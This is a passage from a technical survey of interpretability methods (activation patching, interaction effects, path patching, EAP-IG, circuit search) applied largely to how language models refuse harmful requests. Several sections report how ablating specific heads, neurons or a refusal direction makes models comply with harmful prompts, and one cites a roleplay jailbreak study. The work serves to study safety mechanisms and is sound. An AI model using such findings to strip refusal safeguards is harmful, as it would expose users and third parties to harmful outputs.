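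In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer reduced the logit by much less than the layer ordinarily contributed. Layer 23's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in compensation across prompts.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how each response could hide a component completely. Let x equal the input u, and let the output be x + f. If f is always −x, the output is always 0. If f is 0 as long as x equals u, but becomes u when something changes x, the output is always u. Forcing x to zero leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though x never had a net effect in the first case and produced the entire output before the intervention in the second.

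Earlier work on GPT-2 suggested that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla also self-repairs but was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favor networks that tolerate the damage.

### Why any component can interact with the rest

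Self-repair is one kind of interaction. Any component can interact with the rest of the model, because the residual stream always carries information about the prompt around the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues work out what determines the interaction's size. When the prompt changes, the component's output shifts by δ_M, and everything that bypasses the component shifts by δ_B. Later layers receive only the sum of the component's output and what bypasses it, and this sum is different in each of the four runs.

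If the later layers were linear, δ_M would have the same effect whether or not δ_B was also present, and the interaction would be zero. Attention, MLPs and normalisation are all nonlinear, so the effect of δ_M usually depends on where the sum already is. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an exact expression:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four sums. Second derivatives measure curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of a function changes. The bound that accounted for the small interaction in the gender-bias experiment follows from this expression:

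|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (greatest curvature on the parallelogram)

Suppose the stream is a single number, the outcome is its square, and the baseline value is 0. The component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. The outcomes in the four runs are 0, 1, 4 and 9, so the interaction is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4. The formula gives the same answer, because the second derivative of a square is 2 and 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

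If the outcome levels off as the number rises, the second derivative is negative, and so is the interaction. The component adds little once the bypass has brought the outcome close to its limit. It can therefore look redundant even if the model has no specialised backup for it.

The bound also explains why some benchmarks reveal little about interaction. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights, and researchers use the compiled models to test circuit-finding methods because the correct circuit is known. Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, so changes to different variables usually add. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component on any input. Good results on these models therefore don't show that a method can handle the interactions in trained models.

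### A naming task in GPT-2

The best-known example of backup components comes from indirect object identification, the task on which Makelov and colleagues tested trained directions. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the outcome is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) traced this answer to 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Early heads detect that one name appears twice. S-inhibition heads use that information to make later heads attend less to the repeated name, and three name movers then copy the other name into the answer. Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues also listed eight backup name movers, which they found only by removing the three name movers together and looking at what changed.

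Vaidyanathan and colleagues later ran all four conditions for every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Their baseline prompt contained three different names, none repeated. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. Ranks run from 1 to 144.

| Head | Role | Natural indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect | Rank by natural effect | Rank by total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
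| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 has the largest effect of any head when its treated value is put into the baseline run, but removing its treated value from the ordinary run lowers the metric by only 0.294. For L9H6, the two tests give effects of opposite sign, so an analyst who used only noising would conclude that this name mover harms the answer.

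Noising also gives low ranks to the four backup heads that behave most like name movers. They rank between 4 and 12 by natural indirect effect, but between 15 and 128 by total indirect effect.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. Nine heads help detect the repeated name, and noising ranks all nine in its top 26. Denoising ranks only L5H5 in its top 26 and places the others as low as 139th. Copying the output of one such head into the baseline run has almost no effect, because the other signals it works with are missing. L8H6, the most important head by noising, has a natural indirect effect of about zero for a similar reason.

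These are averages, and the effects vary a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the natural indirect effect is larger than the mean.

### When the two rankings agree

The agreement between the two rankings depends heavily on the prompts. On subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, the rank correlation across GPT-2 small's heads was 0.996. On the naming task it was 0.919 when the baseline prompt swapped the two names, and 0.509 when the baseline used three different names. On Greater-Than, in which the model completes a range of years, it was 0.513. In larger models the correlation fell further, to 0.15 on the naming task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 on Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL. Some of this disagreement may involve heads whose effects are too small for their order to matter much, but the table shows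 that the rankings also disagree about the most important heads.

Similar prompts keep the interaction small, but they can also hide a mechanism. When the baseline prompt swaps the two names, both prompts still contain a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition behave much the same in both runs. Noising then leaves all four induction heads, which help with that detection, out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second with the other baseline. For the same reason, the chemistry head in the earlier example had almost no effect when both prompts were about gases.

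### Interactions between groups

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then treat the best ones as a set. The effect of removing a set need not equal the sum of its members' effects. For any two groups A and B,

effect of removing both = effect of removing A + effect of removing B + cross-interaction

Removing a group here means replacing its treated values with baseline values, so each term is a total indirect effect or a difference between such effects. On the naming task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. But removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, because the cross-interaction was −2.52. (The three terms add to 3.67 after rounding.)

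The 118 other heads help the model slightly while the circuit is working. Once the circuit is removed, they push the answer towards the wrong name, so removing them too raises the logit difference by 1.08. Removing the circuit alone therefore has 129% of the effect of removing all the heads.

A circuit with more than two components has a cross-interaction for every pair, every trio and every larger subset. A circuit of 26 heads has 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets of two or more heads. No analyst can measure all these interactions, and none can be calculated from single-head scores.

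A negative interaction can indicate redundancy or dependence, depending on which interaction is measured. In a single head's interaction with the rest of the model, a negative value means that the head matters less when the rest has its treated values, which suggests redundancy. In the cross-interaction between two groups, defined by the equation above, redundancy gives a positive value because each group matters more once the other is removed. A negative value can mean that one group relies on the other. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a head that detects repetition had negative cross-interactions, as expected if the S-inhibition heads read the output of the repetition-detecting heads.

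Cross-interactions also show that a head's own interaction is only a sign that it may overlap with other components. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers had negative interactions, but their effects hardly changed when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers. These three overlap with something, but apparently not with the name movers they were supposed to replace. Another backup, L10H2, had an interaction of only −0.07, yet its total indirect effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 after the removal. L11H2 went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24.

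The same analysis revealed a previously unreported backup. On the Greater-Than task, removing the MLP in layer 1 of GPT-2 small (numbered from zero) had an effect of 0.374 and removing the one in layer 2 had an effect of 0.517, but removing both had an effect of 1.107. Scoring each MLP separately therefore missed about a fifth of the joint effect.

### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that scoring components one at a time in the intact model cannot find some backups. For example, a head might output nothing until another head fails. Before the failure, its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it are all zero, and an irrelevant head can have exactly the same values.

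Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of primary heads, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. On the naming task, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight known backups roughly tripled their direct contribution. The growth score distinguished those backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score from the intact model alone. The AUROC fell to about 0.40 when they instead removed other sets of three heads, with similar damage to the model, so the score depends on which heads are removed.

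They then tested whether the backups caused the recovery by removing the name movers and holding the eight known backups at their ordinary outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is much stronger evidence of the backups' role than a change in their activity would be.

The method works less well without a known circuit. Across twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the correlation between the growth score and measured repair averaged only 0.123, although eleven of the correlations were positive. The analyst also has to know which components to remove first.

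In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the apparent backup is already active before any removal. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed these neurons in steps from their ordinary values to those on the opposite statement. At each step, they measured how much each of 81 later directions supported the right answer.

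Of the 81 directions, 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat at first and then rise. Of those 68, 52 moved against the signal. One interpretation is that such a direction constantly counteracts the signal and stops doing so when the signal is removed. The late MLPs in Chinchilla fit this description. On the naming task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test also changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and all seven moved against it.

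The fitted lines predicted intermediate steps fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91), but a gentle curve might have done so too. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsehood, and apart from the naming task they studied only one kind of question. Their results show that proportional opposition is common among such directions, but don't rule out dormant backups elsewhere, and a model could easily have both.

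Their way of measuring removal is useful whichever account is right. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 on a true statement and 6 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 5, carries no information about which statement the model received. Setting the neuron to zero puts it 5 units below the midpoint, while the true statement puts it only 1 unit below. Zeroing therefore makes the signal for "true" five times as strong on a true statement, and on a false one it reverses the signal and magnifies it fivefold. Later components may respond to this exaggerated signal, and an analyst could mistake their response for compensation.

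### Holding later components fixed

To measure what a component contributes before others compensate for its loss, an analyst can block the compensation. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, take this idea from philosophical work on causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives whenever Suzy doesn't throw.

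In a model, the facts to hold fixed are the activations of later components, called witnesses. Let W be a set of witnesses. The effect of removing M without letting W respond is

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

On the naming task, removing the backup name movers as a group reduced performance by 0.74, while removing the primary name movers reduced it by only 0.14. With witnesses held fixed, the backups' effect was 0.60 and the primaries' was 1.16. This reversed ranking matched what the heads do in an ordinary run.

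Fixing later components prevents them from compensating, but it also prevents them from passing on the tested component's signal. An S-inhibition head that works entirely through name movers would score zero if every name mover were fixed as a witness. Because an analyst rarely knows which components to fix, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues average the effect over many randomly chosen sets of witnesses. The average depends on how they draw the sets, so it is harder to interpret than a total indirect effect for one component.

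Trying every combination would take far too long. Their search method, JuntaLearner, keeps a score for each head. At every step it draws several sets of heads, favouring heads with high scores, and patches each set into a number of prompts. It then raises the scores of heads in sets with large effects. The sets start large and shrink during the search. A large set may contain both a primary head and its backup, so patching it can reveal their joint effect. The smaller sets help to show which heads matter.

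A large effect on one task could come from heads that the model needs for everything. To detect this, the researchers remove the same heads while the model performs other tasks:

net effect = share of the target effect removed − average share removed on the other tasks

They cap the first share at 1 and count any improvement on another task as 0. If removing ten heads eliminated 80% of the effect on the target task and 30%, 10% and −20% on three others, the collateral damage would be 13% and the net effect 67%. For refusal, the other tasks might include answering harmless questions, following a format or declining for reasons unrelated to harm.

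They tested the method on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a summary score that favours small sets of heads. With one setting per model, it scored 0.65 for the target effect and 0.48 for the net effect, compared with 0.64 and 0.47 for exact patching of one head at a time. In the worst case, its net score was 0.21, compared with 0.12 for patching. Choosing the best setting for each task raised its average net score to 0.54, but this probably overstates the method's performance because the researchers chose those settings using the same score they report.

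Training on sets that shrank from large to small improved every score in all three models, compared with training on single heads. Holding witnesses fixed lowered every score in GPT-2 and Llama, and in Qwen3 it improved the net effect but reduced the other scores. None of the three standard settings used witnesses. The experiments therefore support testing components together more strongly than they support fixing later ones. The search was also faster than exact patching on the largest model, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task instead of 97.

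### Backups in refusal

No published study appears to have reported the interaction for a component when the outcome is refusal. The negative interaction in *From Detection to Refusal* was in the activity of other heads, not in the reply.

Some methods for finding safety heads would miss heads that back each other up. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes one that removes each head in turn and records how far the probability of refusal falls, counting any rise as zero. If two heads detect harmful requests and either is enough to trigger a refusal, both score zero. A second method in the same family builds up a set of heads greedily. It could easily miss both heads too, because neither would look worth adding first.

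The model may still refuse reliably after later training damages one of the two heads, but further damage that would have been harmless before could then end the refusals.

Several refusal studies contain part of the evidence needed to tell whether components interact. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026), replacing the outputs of a group of heads in a Llama model reduced harmful compliance by 81.2 percentage points, while replacing the strongest head alone reduced it by 46.9. This difference doesn't establish interaction, because a group should have a larger effect than its best member even without it. The group's effect has to be compared with the sum of all its members' separate effects. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) patched layers only from the harmless run into the harmful one, so it doesn't measure interaction either.

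*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) comes closest to a set of four runs. It selected 3,000 connections between components, about 1% of the candidates, and tested them on 64 harmful prompts. Its baseline was the same prompt with the refusal direction removed, not a harmless request. The model refused 93.8% of the prompts in ordinary runs and 6.3% in baseline runs. It refused 95.3% when only the selected connections kept their ordinary values, and 20.3% when those connections lost them.

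If these conditions correspond to the four runs, the interaction is 93.8 − 95.3 − 20.3 + 6.3 = −15.5 percentage points, or about ten replies. The ceiling on refusal rates could explain this by itself, since the selected connections alone already bring refusal close to 100%. The 20.3% figure is more informative, because it suggests that nothing outside the selected connections can sustain most of these refusals. The experiment would not reveal backups within the selection, because it removed all 3,000 connections together.

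To study refusal, Weng and colleagues patched an earlier part of the computation and then restored later MLP updates to their original values. In one comparison in Qwen3-8B, this blocked 79.4% of the shift in refusal, so those MLPs seem mostly to pass the signal on. If they had mainly been compensating for the patch, restoring them would have made the shift larger, as it did for the name movers. Restoring randomly chosen MLPs also blocked some of the shift, so the signal doesn't depend on one small set.

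*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) reports results that hint at dependence. Removing a refusal direction often led to answers, but adding it did not reliably produce a coherent refusal. Qwen2.5-7B stopped answering at one strength of addition, but explicit refusals reached 84% only at four times that strength. The direction may depend on other signals that are present only on harmful requests, which would be a positive interaction. Additions that large may also push the model into states where its behaviour is weak evidence about ordinary refusals.

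An analyst can look for backups by scanning all the heads, removing the strongest few, and scanning again. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means scanning 1,024 attention heads twice instead of testing 523,776 pairs. If a head has almost no effect in the first scan but a large one in the second, the analyst can keep the strongest heads removed and hold that head at the value it has when no heads are removed. If refusal falls further, the head had been compensating for the missing ones.

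## From component scores to a circuit

A ranking of heads and MLPs doesn't show how they work together. A high-scoring head might write directly to the output, or it might change what a later MLP computes. To find out which, an analyst has to measure a path-specific effect, the part of an effect that passes through a chosen path.

### Effects along one path

Suppose the prompt supplies a number x, an early head outputs 2x, and a later MLP outputs three times the sum it reads, x + 2x. The outcome adds up everything in the residual stream:

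Y = x + 2x + 3(x + 2x) = 12x

When x rises from 0 to 1, Y rises by 12. If the analyst changes only the head's output from 0 to 2, Y rises by 8. If the analyst makes the same change but holds the MLP at its original value, Y rises by 2. The other 6 units, or 75% of the head's effect, therefore pass through the MLP.

The general procedure uses three runs. Let S₀ be the outcome of the original run, S₁ the outcome when the upstream component changes, and S₂ the outcome when the upstream component changes but the downstream component keeps its original value.

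whole effect of the change = S₁ − S₀

part through the downstream component = S₁ − S₂

remainder = S₂ − S₀

The two parts always sum to the total effect. If the upstream change is the treatment and the downstream component is the mediator, the parts are the total indirect effect and the natural direct effect.

Isolating a single path may require the head to have two values at once, one for the output and another for the MLP. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) therefore give the output and the MLP separate copies of the head. Repeating this for other components eventually gives every path from prompt to output its own copy of the prompt, so the analyst can change the input to one path only. They show that this is a deterministic version of the path-specific effect Pearl defined. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) uses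 path patching to change what MLP 10 writes directly to the output, which separates MLP 10's own contribution from that of the later components that read it.

A 12-layer model has too many paths to test them all. Each path can go through or around each of the 24 modules, which gives about 17 million paths even before we split attention into heads. Researchers usually work with edges instead. An edge is one component's contribution to one input of a later component. Patching an edge changes that contribution, and everything after it recomputes.

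### From attention to MLPs in refusal

Weng and colleagues applied the three-run procedure to refusal. Their measurements on 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models suggested where to intervene. Harmfulness was easier to read from attention updates than from MLP updates in all 36 models. To measure each module's contribution to refusal, they converted the residual stream into token scores before and after the module's update and compared the scores of refusal words with those of compliance words. In all 18 instruction-tuned models, MLPs added more refusal evidence specific to harmful prompts than attention did. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive contribution, compared with 23% in the base models.

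These are readings of activations, so they can't show that the MLPs depend on what attention detects. To test that, the researchers took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and copied attention updates from one prompt's run into the other's, at the position just before the reply. They then repeated the patch while restoring selected later MLP updates to their original values. The table gives the share of the patch's effect that this blocked in models replying without reasoning and, for comparison, the share blocked by restoring the same number of MLPs chosen at random from the layers after the patch.

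| Model | Attention copied from | Selected MLPs restored | Random later MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful to harmless | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmful to harmless | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | Harmless to harmful | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma4-12B | Harmful to harmless | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma4-12B | Harmless to harmful | 87% | 84% |

In Qwen3.5-9B, restoring the selected MLPs blocked only 19% and 11% of the patch's effect. In Llama, copying harmless values into the harmful run had no clear effect to block.

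A further control restored attention updates instead of MLP updates at the same later layers, using 50 pairs that were not used to choose the layers. Restoring the MLPs blocked 26.5% of the effect in Llama, 79.4% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in Gemma. Restoring attention blocked 19.2% of the effect in Gemma but increased it by 15.4% in Llama and 34.6% in Qwen3-8B, apparently because later attention in those two models was counteracting the patch. Llama's MLP figure may be lower partly because this control restored two layers, while the main experiment restored five.

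The results are good evidence that much of the attention signal reaches the output through later MLPs, at least in three of the four models. They are weaker evidence that the selected MLPs in particular carry it, because random ones did nearly as well in Gemma. The experiment also has no fourth run, in which the MLPs take their changed values while attention keeps its original ones, so we can't calculate the interaction between the attention signal and the MLPs.

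The complete replies changed in the same way. Copying attention updates from harmful prompts raised refusals on 100 harmless prompts from 14 to 58 in Gemma, and restoring the MLPs brought them back to 16. In Qwen3-8B the counts were 11, 39 and 14. When the same two models reasoned before answering, the patch added only one or two refusals, so the evidence for this route comes mostly from direct answers.

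### Why researchers approximate edge effects

Weng and colleagues chose two groups of modules in advance, but a search for a circuit has to consider every edge. The number of edges grows quickly because each attention head has three inputs, and every earlier component contributes to each of them. The head's queries and keys determine which positions it draws on, and its values determine what it copies from them. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 lead into attention heads. Testing each edge on 100 pairs of prompts would take more than three million patched runs for just one direction of patching.

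Gradients make this much cheaper. Let z be the current value of an activation and z* the value the analyst wants to insert. If the outcome changes roughly in a straight line between them, then

Y(z*) − Y(z) ≈ (z* − z) · ∂Y/∂z

Here ∂Y/∂z is the gradient, or how quickly the outcome changes with each coordinate of z. Edge attribution patching scores every edge by multiplying its activation difference by the gradient. Running the model once on each prompt gives all the activation differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

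The run that supplies the gradient determines which effect the score approximates:

natural indirect effect ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · gradient on the harmless run

total indirect effect ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · gradient on the harmful run

Both formulas use the same activation difference, so in this approximation the interaction appears only as a change in the gradient between the two runs. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) gives a version that multiplies the gradient by the activation itself, which approximates the effect of a different intervention, setting the activation to zero.

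### When the gradient misleads

The approximation fails when the outcome is nonlinear. Suppose the treatment moves z from 0 to 3 and the outcome is tanh(z), which rises steeply near z = 0 and then levels off just below 1.

| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.995 |
| Gradient at z = 0 | 3 |
| Gradient at z = 3 | 0.03 |
| Average gradient at five midpoints | 0.995 |

At z = 0 the slope is 1, and multiplying it by the distance of 3 gives three times the true change. At z = 3 the curve is almost flat, so the estimate misses nearly the whole effect. The midpoint method divides the interval into five equal parts and takes the slope at the middle of each, at 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7. The average slope is about 0.332, and multiplying it by 3 gives an estimate of 0.995.

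Refusal may be almost certain on a harmful run, so an analyst who uses gradients from that run risks the error at z = 3. A head could score near zero even though patching it would remove most of the refusal. Backup components can also give a head a low score, but then exact patching would show a small effect too.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply the averaging idea to whole networks. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), runs the model on m blends of the two prompts. Each blend mixes the vectors that represent the prompts' tokens, moving step by step from the baseline to the treatment. For an edge from component u to component v,

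score = (u's output on a − u's output on a′) · average over the blends of ∂Y/∂(v's input)

They found that five blends were enough in GPT-2 small. Their version takes each slope at the end of an interval, which would give 0.70 in the tanh example. Taking it at the midpoint requires no more compute and is usually more accurate.

Averaging also makes it possible to use a distance between output distributions as the outcome. The simpler method would give every edge a score of zero, because both the distance and its gradient are zero when nothing has changed.

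EAP-IG changes all the components together, and this affects what its scores mean. Take the earlier formula in which p stands for the prompt and c for the component, and let both rise from 0 to 1 at the same rate. If the formula also holds between the four runs, the average slope for the component is

natural indirect effect + ½ × interaction

This is halfway between the natural and total indirect effects. It gives 3.5 in the first constructed refusal example, but 4.5 both when either route is enough for refusal and when both are needed. A real network won't follow the formula exactly, but the example shows that an accurate average gradient can fail to distinguish a redundant component from an essential one. An analyst should therefore check the highest-scoring components with exact patches in both directions.

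### Building and testing the circuit

The simplest way to turn scores into a circuit is to keep the n edges with the largest absolute scores. Edges that reduce refusal are also part of how the model computes its answer, so keeping only positive edges would give a circuit that refuses more strongly but describes the model less well.

Some of the selected edges won't be on any route from input to output. If a component has no incoming edges in the circuit, all its inputs have baseline values, so it can't carry information about the treatment. If it has no outgoing edges, its output can't affect the reply. The analyst removes the edges connected to such components and adds the next-best edges until the circuit has n edges, all on routes from input to output. Another procedure works backwards from the output, at each step adding the strongest edge that leads into the circuit so far.

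To test the circuit, the analyst runs the model on the harmful prompt but replaces the contribution of every edge outside the circuit with its value from the harmless run. Faithfulness is then

(Y(circuit only) − Y(a′)) / (Y(a) − Y(a′))

If the log-odds of refusal are 5 on the harmful prompt and −4 on the harmless one, a circuit that gives 3.65 by itself is 85% faithful, because it recovers 7.65 of the 9-point difference. The recovered amount is close to the circuit's natural indirect effect, but components inside the circuit recompute from partly replaced inputs and may not reach their usual treated values.

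The removal test does the reverse by giving edges in the circuit harmless values and letting all the others carry the harmful prompt's signal. The drop in the outcome approximates the circuit's total indirect effect. Both tests are necessary because a circuit with a backup can be highly faithful yet make little difference when removed.

Averaging faithfulness over prompts can hide errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the total effect is 10 on each of two prompts, and the circuit reproduces 15 on one and 5 on the other. Its average faithfulness is 100%, although it is wrong by half on both. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by averaging the size of the error on each input, which gives an error of 50% here. They applied the measure to a standard account of how a two-layer model repeats a phrase it has seen earlier in a text. The account's three claims about which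 paths matter explained 49–64% of the effect when tested separately, but only 28% when tested together. A revised version with more paths explained 49%.

A circuit that resembles a known one still needs these tests. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with plain edge attribution patching on six simple tasks. Both methods recovered most of the components in circuits previously found by patching, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on many of the tasks. A few missing edges can disconnect a circuit that contains nearly all the right components.

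### A circuit for refusal steering

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used EAP-IG to trace how a refusal vector changes complete replies. The treatment is a vector added to the model's activations, and the prompt is the same in both runs. Adding the vector makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. The total effect is the effect of the vector, so the circuit describes how the model responds to steering but not the earlier steps by which it recognises a harmful request.

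They analysed prompts on which steering had switched the reply between refusal and compliance. They fed the model the steered reply one token at a time. The outcome at each position was the difference between the logits of the token the steered model preferred and the token the unsteered model preferred. They skipped positions where both models preferred the same token, computed a score for every edge at each remaining position, and averaged the scores over positions and replies. They repeated the procedure using the unsteered replies as the fixed text. The blends here are runs with the steering vector at partial strength.

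Only edges after the point of steering can differ between the two runs, so the search covered only those. The table shows the number of edges needed to reach 85% faithfulness.

| Model | Edges searched | Edges in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

When Cheng and colleagues instead kept only the edges outside the circuit, almost none of the steering effect remained. This suggests that there is no substantial backup elsewhere, but the effect may also have disappeared because removing the circuit cut off most of the signal at its source, so any later backups received little of it. In Gemma, the vector has only 188 edges out of the layer where it enters, and about 71 of them are in the circuit.

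The researchers also compared three ways of obtaining the vector in Gemma and Llama. One takes the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and the other two train a vector to produce the desired replies. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction), but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more. Overlap here is the number of shared edges divided by the size of the smaller circuit, so a small circuit wholly inside a large one would score 100%. The overlap was also high between circuits of equal size.

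Swapping the circuits is a stronger test. A circuit found with one vector reproduced most of the effect of another, while random circuits of twice the size reproduced less than 10%. But the three methods are not fully independent, because Cheng and colleagues applied all the vectors at the same layer and used the average-difference vector to generate the harmful answers on which they trained the other two. Some agreement would be expected for those reasons alone.

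Holding the attention patterns, which determine which positions each head reads from, as they were without steering reduced the success of steering by only 8.8% on average. Fixing the values that heads copy reduced it by 64%. The vector therefore works mainly by changing what heads copy. An ordinary harmful prompt may work differently. The vector is present at every token position from the start, but the information in a single harmful word has to move from its own position to the end of the prompt, so attention patterns may matter much more.

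Cheng and colleagues also measure faithfulness on fixed text, so a circuit running alone might still write a different reply.

### Searching for a circuit directly

Another approach finds the circuit by optimisation instead of scoring edges. It attaches a switch to every component and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The optimiser adjusts all the switches together so that the remaining network behaves as required, with a penalty for each component kept. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the method rounds each switch when running the model and treats it as continuous when calculating gradients.

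*SafeSeek* and *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) both search for refusal circuits in this way. In the table, a reply is harmful if Llama Guard classifies it as unsafe.

| | *SafeSeek*, Llama-3.1-8B | Yu and colleagues, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Attention heads and MLP neurons | MLP neurons only |
| Objective | One set of components must refuse, another must comply; penalties for size and overlap | The circuit must refuse and everything outside it must comply; penalty for size |
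| Share kept | 0.32% of heads, 1.38% of neurons | 0.74–0.80% of neurons |
| Only the circuit kept | Harmful replies: 0.0% | Refusals: 100%, against 16–48% in the intact models |
| Share removed | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | The same circuit |
| Circuit removed | Harmful replies: 0.8% → 96.9% | Refusals: 0% |

*SafeSeek* keeps one set of components in one test and removes a different set in the other. Of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the kept set has about 3 and the removed set about 31. At least 28 of the removed heads are therefore outside the kept set, which supposedly produces refusal by itself. Each result is evidence only about its own set, and neither set has passed both tests.

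The result with only the circuit kept is also hard to interpret, because a network that produces nonsense produces no harmful replies either. *SafeSeek* reports this problem in another experiment, where one version of the search seemed to eliminate unwanted replies but reduced the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to zero. The removal result is more convincing, because harmful replies have to be coherent and the model still scored 67.6% on the same test after the removal.

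Yu and colleagues count refusals directly and use the same circuit in both tests. But the intact Mistral model refused 16% of the harmful prompts, while their circuit refused all of them, so the circuit is a badly unfaithful description of the intact model. The objective rewards refusal whether or not the original model would have refused, so the search may have assembled a network that refuses from parts that ordinarily do something else.

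They tested removal on a second set of harmful prompts and compared it with removing the same number of random neurons.

| Model | Refusals, intact | Circuit removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 1% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% | 1% | 42% |

The circuit clearly matters more than the random neurons, although each model had only one random set. In Qwen, damaging random neurons alone removed more than half of the refusals. Yu and colleagues present the results as evidence of refusal circuits in models that have only been pretrained, but their Mistral model had already been trained to follow instructions.

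Independent searches on the same model found different circuits, with an average overlap of 0.26 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either circuit). For two circuits of equal size, about 41% of each is shared, far more than chance would give for sets this small. Yu and colleagues conclude that the model contains several redundant refusal circuits. However, removing one circuit cut refusals almost to zero, which should not happen if the others were working backups. The shared neurons may be essential to all the circuits. It is also possible that many small subsets of a network can produce refusals once a search has selected them for it.

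### Whether removal shows an indirect effect

Both searches remove components by setting them to zero, so their results do not directly measure an indirect effect between a harmful and a harmless prompt. As with the controlled direct effect at zero, the outcome can change even when a component mediates nothing. Let x be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let k be a component that always outputs 1. The log-odds of refusal are

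Y = 6x + 4k − 7

Setting k to zero lowers the log-odds on the harmful request from 3 to −1, so the model probably complies. k would look essential in a removal test, and removing a random component of the same size might have no effect. But the indirect effect of k is zero, because k has the same value on both prompts.

Keeping only the circuit has a similar weakness when all the test prompts are harmful, as in the refusal tests of Yu and colleagues. A circuit that refuses every request would score 100% but could not explain how the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones.

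An analyst can check a circuit found by optimisation without repeating the search. Using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the analyst sets each component to its value from the other prompt instead of to zero. Doing this in both directions gives the circuit's total and natural indirect effects. Cheng and colleagues use replacement values from real runs, but for an artificial treatment. Weng and colleagues use natural pairs of prompts, but they test a route between groups of modules and do not search for a complete circuit.

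## Testing whether refusal passes through a proposed direction

A refusal direction can be tested for control and for mediation. It gives control if changing a model's activations along the direction changes whether the model refuses. It is a mediator if, without intervention, the difference between a harmful and a harmless request affects the reply through that direction. A direction can give almost complete control over refusal while carrying little of this ordinary effect.

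Suppose x is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, z is how far the activation extends along the direction (its coordinate), and the log-odds of refusal are

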